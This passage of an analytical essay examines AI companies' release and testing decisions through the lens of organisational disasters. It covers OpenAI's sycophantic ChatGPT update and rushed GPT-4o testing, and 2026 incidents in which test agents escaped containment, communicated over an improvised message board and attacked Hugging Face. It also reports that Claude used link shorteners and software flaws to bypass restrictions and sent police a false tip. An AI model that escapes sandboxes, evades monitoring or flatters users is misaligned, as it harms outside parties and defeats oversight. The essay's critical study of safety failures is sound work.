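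The concealment also weakens one of Barkett and colleagues' lessons, that an organisation can complete every safety process and still have a catastrophe. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. But a certification isn't a fair test of the review process if the company withholds information the reviewers need.

### Whether AI companies show the same pattern

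Barkett and colleagues claim that all four mechanisms are already visible at AI companies. The evidence for production pressure is strong, since these companies compete closely and have promised to spend enormous sums. The paper also argues that people who urge caution now bear the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. But the works it cites for this include the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and a 2014 book by Bostrom, neither of which examined a company's release decisions.

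A company's written rules can't show who has to prove what in practice when people disagree about a release. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before release, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release. NASA's written procedures also put it on the people who wanted to launch, but Thiokol's managers still ended up trying to prove that the boosters would fail. Only a record of what people said in release meetings could show who actually bore the burden.

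Safe releases can plausibly create false assurance, and Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which AI agents escaped containment during testing, as a sign that the danger is real. A run of safe releases is still some evidence of safety, but it is a mistake to apply it to conditions that the earlier releases never tested. Safe releases of weaker models may be poor evidence about a much stronger one, just as the shuttle's 24 safe flights were poor evidence about a launch with the O-rings at 31°F.

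The paper's evidence for structural secrecy comes largely from researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety. Their departures don't show that information failed to reach company leaders. The leaders may have heard the warnings and rejected them, in which case better reporting channels would achieve little.

The claim about oversight has a different weakness. Oversight can erode only if it was once independent, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic". AI companies share Boeing's conflict of interest because they assess their own products, but that conflict didn't develop through decades of growing trust between a regulator and an industry.

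Deviance is also hard to identify where nobody has agreed on a norm. NASA originally expected no damage to the O-rings, so anyone could measure the drift from that standard. An AI company that loosens its safety framework may be drifting, or it may have learned that the old rule was pointless. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and propose checking whether a change followed new safety information, which would suggest learning, or a competitor's move, which would suggest normalisation. The test would help, but a rival's release can add competitive pressure and also provide new safety information by showing how such a model behaves in use.

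AI companies discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. It is uncertain whether this openness protects them. Thiokol's engineers discussed the O-rings for years, and the discussion helped persuade people that the problem was under control.

### Organisations that had no accident

Barkett and colleagues looked only at organisations that had disasters, much as the shuttle's managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings. They chose the cases for their detailed records and accept that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. But without a comparison with organisations that had no disaster, it isn't clear that the mechanisms make one more likely.

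Finding all four mechanisms in three disasters is stronger evidence that they matter if they are less common elsewhere. Suppose 80% of organisations that run dangerous technology have all four. If the mechanisms had no effect on accidents, three disasters picked at random would all show them 51% of the time. If they doubled the risk of disaster, the figure would be 70%, so finding them in all three cases would be only weak evidence that they matter. But if only 20% of organisations had them, the same finding would be more than four times as likely with a doubled risk as with no effect.

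The mechanisms are probably common. Vaughan attributes structural secrecy at NASA to "conditions common to all organizations". Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of these dynamics in all five industries it covered, from healthcare to nuclear power. AI companies are therefore more likely to have them too, but their presence is less likely to distinguish a company heading for disaster from one that isn't.

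Investigators also search much harder after a disaster. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. A search that large would probably also find some ignored warnings and uncomfortable emails at a company with a spotless safety record.

Case studies can still show how a decision went wrong. Comparing accident rates could not have revealed what happened when Thiokol's staff left the conference call. A common cause can also be worth removing. If nearly every driver speeds, speeding won't predict who crashes, but slowing everyone down would still save lives.

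Some research on company records does include organisations that stayed out of trouble. Firms that just met their earnings forecasts had more injuries than other firms, which supports the claim about production pressure. Chilean inspection stations became more lenient when a rival opened, which suggests that assessors who depend on customers make poor overseers. Neither study tests structural secrecy or whether the four mechanisms together lead to rare disasters.

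A fairer test for AI would compare companies that face similar competition but differ in who can stop a release. Researchers would have to count near misses, because serious accidents are too rare, and someone outside each company would have to check the count, because a careless company may also be careless about recording them.

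## Release decisions at AI companies, 2022 to 2025

The public record of AI companies' release decisions is much thinner than the record on *Challenger*. It consists mostly of the companies' own accounts, interviews with employees who often stay anonymous, and testimony from a 2026 trial. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

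### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

When GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of an update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to small groups of users and compares their reactions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The article reports that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

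OpenAI also has experts talk to each candidate model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, reported that one candidate, HH, felt off. It tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI launched it anyway and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

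OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that Friday. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The company writes that it had to choose whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that launching was "the wrong call". The evidence for the warning, the launch and the withdrawal therefore doesn't depend on anonymous sources. But the newspaper's account goes further than the company's on three points.

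| Point | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| The A/B test | Users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users were also more likely to return daily, according to four employees |
| The testers' warning | Some testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | Model Behavior set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees |
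| The restored version | It gave "more balanced responses" | It was also sycophantic, though it had improved at maths, science and coding |

If Model Behavior had identified sycophancy before the launch, OpenAI overrode a specific warning about behaviour that its guidelines told its models to avoid, whereas a vague unease among testers would have given it less to act on. Both accounts could be true if the discussion in the chat channel was left out of the formal test results. The people who approved the launch might then have received a weaker warning than the team could have given them.

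### Why user numbers outweighed the testers' warning

OpenAI's launch process gave little formal weight to concerns about a model's personality. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users. Some researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process didn't yet include their work. It also had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Without a score or a limit, the testers were in much the same position as Roger Boisjoly the night before the *Challenger* launch, when he couldn't quantify the danger of cold O-rings.

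The A/B test couldn't fill this gap, because users' approval had also helped to train the model. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this helped to weaken the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in a test of whether users approved of it.

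Invented numbers can illustrate how informative the testers' opinion could have been. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and users like sycophantic updates as often as good ones. A favourable A/B test then leaves the probability of sycophancy at 10%. If expert testers object to 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of the others, an objection raises that probability to 31%. The objection would still probably be a false alarm, but it would justify a closer look.

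More frequent use wasn't clearly good for users either. In autumn 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it makes daily return visits a doubtful measure of benefit. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure to the newspaper, saying that people return because ChatGPT is useful.

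Nick Turley, who oversaw the update, said in an interview that in early 2023 OpenAI hired a company to track usage, and that the decision was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the people developing the product considered the rate at which users returned an important measure of progress. This resembles the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which people give more attention to the measured parts of a job and less to the rest.

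### Error, self-interest or disregard

The decision to launch HH could have been an honest error. The formal results were good, some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI could undo an update within days, which limited the harm a mistake could do. OpenAI also explained its reasoning publicly, which a company hiding a known danger would be unlikely to do.

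The missing test is harder to explain as bad luck. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021. Even earlier, OpenAI's staff had argued about Replika, an app that used the company's technology and whose users became attached to chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the newspaper that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was talking about training chatbots to keep people coming back, not about HH in particular.

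Ordinary self-interest may plausibly explain why OpenAI had tracked return visits for two years but had no launch test for sycophancy. The company put more effort into finding out whether people liked its product than whether they liked it for bad reasons. But competing research priorities could have had the same result. Neither account shows who made the final decision on HH or what that person stood to gain.

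There is no good evidence that anyone expected HH to harm users and released it regardless. But OpenAI replaced it with GG, an earlier version from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, soon acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Even if nobody at OpenAI had noticed GG's flaw when restoring it, the company knew soon afterwards, so ignorance can't explain why GG remained available. Altman also called the updates "annoying", so the company may have regarded sycophancy as an irritation and weighed it against improvements that users also wanted.

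Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine went to hospital. The HH version was available for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions. The timing alone also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the crises.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model that outside psychiatrists judged safer. The company then estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This information comes from four anonymous employees who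 could see the company's internal messages.

The memo is good evidence of commercial pressure in October, but it can't show why OpenAI approved HH six months earlier. OpenAI could have met the growth target without making ChatGPT less safe, for example by making it better at coding. By October the company could also measure some of the harm, so an employee who objected to a more engaging version would have had figures to cite. After the April launch, OpenAI had promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test looked good.

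### One week to test GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first major opportunity to apply the Preparedness Framework's tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A *Washington Post* investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, found that the company squeezed these tests into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to finish in time for a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

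A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators waiting in several cities. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She added that it had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them. OpenAI said separately that more than 70 external experts had helped assess GPT-4o's risks.

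Both sides therefore agree that the review was rushed, but disagree about whether the rush made it worse. The party is weak evidence of bias, because the employees who complained also expected the model to pass, but it does show how awkward a bad result would have been. The preparedness team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour is a fallback plan that the preparedness representative said he had agreed with the company's leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Testers could then report a danger without forcing the company to cancel the launch, which should have made reporting easier. However, the representative had reason to defend his team's work, and the leaders never had to carry out the plan.

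This is a clear case of production pressure, and it would be one even if the tests were accurate. No source claims that OpenAI skipped a required test or released GPT-4o despite a known catastrophic risk, so the evidence for deliberate disregard is weak. It isn't clear that the company made an error, but the lack of a catastrophe doesn't prove that one week was enough, because a rushed test and a careful one give the same result when a model is safe. More time for these tests probably wouldn't have prevented the problems of April 2025, because the tests measured catastrophic abilities, not flattery.

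### What Altman told colleagues about GPT-4

The dispute over GPT-4 is about whether OpenAI's leaders bypassed a safety review and misled colleagues about it. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, says that in 2021 the two companies set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release, and that they used these processes for GPT-4.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. *OpenAI #12*, which includes Zvi's commentary on Hagey's article, describes a similar dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati,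 the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need the safety board's review. The head lawyer denied telling Altman this.

Murati has since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When lawyers asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth about the legal clearance, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. The GPT-4 Turbo allegation is therefore better supported than the one about the three enhancements, which comes from Hagey's insiders.

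Altman rejects the accusation of dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them, Altman said he didn't know what they had said but disagreed with it. He attributed his brief dismissal in November 2023 to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Fortune (2024) reports that the law firm WilmerHale, which examined 30,000 documents for OpenAI, also found a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. According to The Decoder, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who became directors after the dismissal, cited that review when they rejected criticism from the former directors Toner and Tasha McCauley.

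But the WilmerHale investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, so outsiders can't check what the lawyers concluded about the safety board. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports a verdict that doesn't settle the matter either, because the case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins and the jury didn't have to decide what Altman had told his colleagues about safety approvals.

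The witnesses against Altman have interests of their own. Toner, McCauley and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, helped to dismiss him and have reason to defend that decision, and Murati now runs another AI company. Their accounts also aren't fully independent of one another. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified that he collected screenshots about Altman's conduct after at least one independent director asked him to, and Zvi writes that many of the screenshots came from Murati.

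The safety board's minutes could show whether Altman was wrong about the three enhancements, but not why. He may have misremembered, heard a conditional answer as a yes because he wanted to ship the features, or known that the board hadn't approved them. The GPT-4 Turbo allegation is harder to explain innocently because the head lawyer denied giving such advice, although Altman could have misunderstood him or spoken to someone else in the legal department.

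Both alleged misstatements made it easier to release a product, which is consistent with either self-interest or deceit. However, the people who collected the examples were investigating Altman's honesty and had no reason to record occasions when he had been too cautious. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman could always find "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, and that the directors stopped believing him only after years of such incidents. A long series of incidents is stronger evidence than one, provided the directors didn't start reading innocent incidents as suspicious once they distrusted him.

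Even a properly approved release may not have been tested well. Nathan Labenz, who volunteered to look for dangers in GPT-4 before its release, writes in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the testing "wasn't up to par". It had only about 30 participants, and he thought half of them were barely engaged. He is a named, first-hand witness, but he saw only the part of the process he took part in.

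### Microsoft's test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a chatbot called Sydney on Bing users in India. The chatbot used GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, and the companies' joint safety board hadn't approved the test. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report retold by Windows Central, an independent director of OpenAI learned of the test from an employee, after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it.

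Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, also testified in the Musk case that the test came before the safety board's review, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She said a company needs safety processes that it knows people are following reliably, though she didn't think this model posed a huge risk.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Zvi writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test. Madhyamam, retelling a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that OpenAI advised against the test, that Microsoft ran it without clearance and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. If Madhyamam's account is right, Altman may not have mentioned the test because he didn't know about it.

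The test produced a warning on November 23, 2022, when a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had replied, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the quoted replies were authentic, but they resembled what other people saw after Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. The chatbot threatened some users and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns because the problems tended to appear in long ones.

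Microsoft may also have had a warning from its partner, OpenAI. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing. Unlike the public forum post, this warning is known only through press reports.

Honest error is a reasonable explanation if the complaint never reached the people who approved the launch. One post on a support forum is easy to miss, but a public test is supposed to find such problems, and a company that doesn't read the complaints loses much of the test's benefit. Microsoft introduced the five-turn limit within weeks of launching and could presumably have done so beforehand. This suggests that its managers either didn't know how badly the chatbot could behave or didn't take it seriously enough. Their hope of winning search users from Google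 gave them a commercial reason to hurry, but there is no direct evidence of how that affected their judgement.

The missing approval is stronger evidence of disregard than the chatbot's behaviour, since anyone who knew the rule and started the test before getting approval broke it knowingly. They could still have believed that the test was harmless and the review a formality. Semafor reported that Microsoft didn't initially disclose its test of the chatbot in India, but also credited the company with a history of leadership on AI safety. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw later told the *New York Times* that the test hadn't used GPT-4, but the company then confirmed that it had. Shaw may have been trying to conceal a breach of the rules, or he may have unknowingly repeated false information from colleagues.

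## Warnings missed before the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, but its staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. They had several chances to stop the tests, but each time the tests continued or soon resumed.

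Most of what is known about those decisions comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. METR and Redwood Research also investigated but did not review the earlier warnings, because OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### From the first warning to the breach

Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's account shows only that this one team knew, and does not identify the team or describe what it did next, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "knew" of the problem in late May. Pausing the work would have delayed research, but telling the security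 staff would have taken almost no effort.

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which on-call staff traced to a hacking test. They found that the agents had improvised a message board and were using it to move through the network, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. So two weeks before the breach, staff understood roughly what was happening.

They may have had a reasonable explanation for it. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert from such a test is less surprising than one from elsewhere. Stopping the test would have wasted some computing time and delayed the results. It is not clear that it would have delayed a product, because at least one of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI has since started building a tool to halt tests quickly across the company, which suggests that stopping one in June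 was harder than it should have been.

Late on July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

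By then the responders knew that agents had broken into one of OpenAI's own systems, and on-call staff had identified the message board more than a week earlier. Yet OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This looks like the kind of structural secrecy Vaughan found at NASA.

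This was probably the easiest time to stop, because the tests were already paused. Nobody had to interrupt a colleague's work, and another week's pause would have meant only a week's delay. Instead, the responders repaired the flaw they had found, much as the shuttle engineers found and fixed a local cause each time an O-ring was damaged. That repair would have been enough for one piece of faulty software, but not for agents that would look for another way out.

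The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to look further, and on July 20 they found evidence that their own agents were involved. They told Hugging Face, began shutting down the tests and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

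Once leaders understood the problem, they accepted much greater setbacks. OpenAI halted all work on the research model by July 25 and later slowed its model development, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

That makes a pause in June look worthwhile, but the on-call staff had to weigh a certain delay against a disaster that seemed unlikely. Even a responder who judged the risk correctly could have let the test run if they considered only OpenAI's own losses, because outsiders would bear much of the harm from a breach.

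### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says its leaders missed the significance of those signals, which is plausible. The company describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, and people often fail to recognise a new kind of accident until it has happened.

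The claim is also convenient for OpenAI, because a company under investigation would much rather admit that its leaders missed a warning than that they ignored one. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week that the company published its findings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and The Next Web reports that 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. The messages that staff sent each other between June 27 and July 7 could show whether leaders missed the warning or ignored it, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

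OpenAI also points out that its internal tests had weaker safeguards than its products. It had turned off the filters that stop its public models from hacking because the tests were meant to measure everything the models could do. That was a good reason to turn off the filters, but not to monitor the agents poorly. OpenAI already offered its customers an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before an agent takes them. The company later ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

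OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had used it mainly for internal coding work and not for research tests. Self-interest could explain why the company protected its products better than its tests, since customers notice an unsafe product but nobody outside the company sees a badly monitored test. But staff may have honestly believed that tests in a closed environment didn't need close monitoring.

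### What two employees told executives

The best evidence of production pressure dates from before the first of these warnings reached the on-call staff. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the breach, telling them that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

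This is stronger evidence than most employee testimony, because the reporters saw the messages themselves. It also records the reason executives gave at the time, which investigators usually have to reconstruct afterwards. The executives cited the release date, rather than arguing that the monitoring was adequate or that the employees had misunderstood the risk.

Even so, the emails don't prove that the deadline caused the breach. Staff saw the June 27 alert and decided not to act on it, so better monitoring might only have produced more alerts like it. The research model behind most of the attack also had no release date, although the same tests covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. Deadlines may have shaped how the company ran its tests in general, even if nobody was thinking about one on June 27.

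*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) summarises other parts of the newspaper's article in Chinese. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. This doesn't establish who answered the emails. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but acknowledged it needs to improve faster.

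### Self-interest or poor information flow

Executives received a general warning that monitoring was weak and set it aside to protect the schedule. On-call staff later had specific evidence that agents were misbehaving, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents apparently didn't learn what it meant. An executive who had read the warning emails and then heard about the message board would have had good reason to stop the tests, but there is no sign that anyone connected the two.

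Each failure could have made the other worse. A company in a hurry is less likely to spend time deciding who must hear about an alert, and executives who never hear about alerts can keep believing that rushing is harmless. OpenAI has since promised to define which events staff must escalate and who may pause a test, so these rules were probably unclear before.

Deliberate disregard is harder to establish. The executives knew that two employees were worried, but the emails don't show that they expected agents to attack another company. They may have considered the risk small, perhaps because believing so let them keep to their schedule. No public evidence shows what the on-call staff stood to gain or lose, so honest error is the simplest explanation of their advice.

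The fact that every decision favoured carrying on is weak evidence of bias, because a needless halt would have left no accident to investigate. A record of how often OpenAI's on-call staff had halted other tests that turned out to be harmless would be more informative. If they did so regularly, they were not simply protecting the schedule.

Under one of its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In June, the on-call staff asked whether the evidence required them to stop, as Thiokol's managers had looked for proof that the boosters would fail. They would now need evidence that it was safe to continue.

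Faster detection alone would have a limited effect. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the June alert came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

The rules also depend on employees being willing to report bad news. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the breach. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. The three wrote in a joint letter that colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

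OpenAI says the three employees it dismissed repeatedly broke its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. It has not published the details, and the former employees have their own reputations to defend, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But even a justified dismissal can discourage warnings if the remaining staff don't know what their colleagues did wrong.

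### Claude's unintended actions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to look for similar failures. Two days later, on July 23, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests. According to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three cases, and that the earliest, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months.

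The first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test and Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

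OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic took much longer to notice its own cases. No public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic saw a warning and let those tests continue. Nobody looked, which resembles the experiments in which people chose not to find out how their decisions affected a stranger, but Anthropic's staff may simply have trusted the partner's set-up. Checking after a rival's accident is also what an honest company would do, since the accident was new evidence that such things could happen.

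In October, Anthropic described a broader set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

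On July 18, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which was about the murder. In the tip, it claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

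The people who designed this test considered the risks and wrote a list of forbidden actions, but they overlooked one, which looks like an honest error. Letting the model act on real websites was more questionable, because any gap in the list could then affect strangers. Copies would have been safer, but somebody would have had to build them. It isn't known whether cost or time influenced the decision.

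The police department's filter marked the tip as spam, so detectives never acted on it. The incident was a near miss for the investigation, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A false tip can waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person, and they can't correct for it until somebody tells them it is false.

The two-month delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Being slow to notice the tip suggests poor monitoring, but being slow to report it after that would be better evidence of self-interest, because the company would have known about a mistake that was embarrassing to admit. Without the date on which staff first saw the tip, it isn't possible to tell how much of the delay came from each.

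Anthropic had a financial reason to keep quiet because its shares were due to begin trading within weeks. It published the report anyway, which is evidence against deliberate concealment, although hiding bad news from future shareholders would also have carried legal risks. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which may be accurate, but it has a conflict of interest in grading its own incidents. Outsiders can check few of the cases because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to protect their systems.

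Both companies now rely less on an employee's judgement in the moment. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a system the company built that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and then alerts a person. An employee must then restart the test to continue it, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff in June only had to leave theirs running.

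## Company safety commitments when they became costly

While the hacking tests were running, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop them. A company can make part of such a decision in advance by promising in its safety framework to add certain safeguards or stop if a model reaches a given level of danger.

### Deciding before the temptation arrives

An early promise should help against ordinary self-interest because the people making it don't yet know which answer will suit them. In the negotiation experiment about the road accident, students who read the file before learning which side they were on disagreed much less about the likely ruling than students who learned their side first. Similarly, people at a company who set a limit two years ahead don't know which model will reach it, who will be up for promotion or what a rival will be about to release. They do know that the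 company will want to release something, so they are less neutral than those students were.

A safety rule also has a lower expected cost when a company adopts it than when the rule requires a delay. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a rule will ever delay a launch, and the delay would cost $500 million. Adopting the rule has an expected cost of $50 million, which the company might recover through easier recruitment and a better reputation. Once a model triggers the rule, the company faces the full $500 million. If it cares only about money, it will keep the promise only if every way of avoiding the delay costs more than that. If amending the rule would cost $100 million in lost goodwill, the company would amend it. Reinterpreting the rule might cost nothing, because outsiders might never notice.

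The people who interpret and amend these promises are often the people who want to launch. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* assigns "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who also decides on releases and proposes policy changes with the chief executive. The board has to approve the changes and the company publishes them, so an amendment is much easier to see than a generous interpretation.

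Even a promise that a company can amend may change what its staff do. In explaining the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says the old one led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It says it added these safeguards even in some cases where it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Motivated reasoning would have led it to do the opposite. But this is Anthropic's own account, and it describes the cost of the safeguards as reasonable, so these cases don't show what it would do if a safeguard were very expensive.

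### How much the companies promise

Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

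The frameworks were clearest about how the company decides whether to go ahead, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% on this. They were much vaguer about what would make it stop. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so a company that didn't pause would hardly be breaking its commitment. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

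Companies can have an honest reason for vague wording, since nobody knows exactly which tests will suit a model that doesn't exist yet. But vague wording also leaves room for bias, just as cases without a clear answer did for the auditors. The scores have three limits: they measure what companies wrote down rather than what they did, their criteria build on earlier work by one of the paper's authors, and they predate the 2026 revisions.

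### The computing power promised to OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised this "superalignment" team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, the team's two leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded it.

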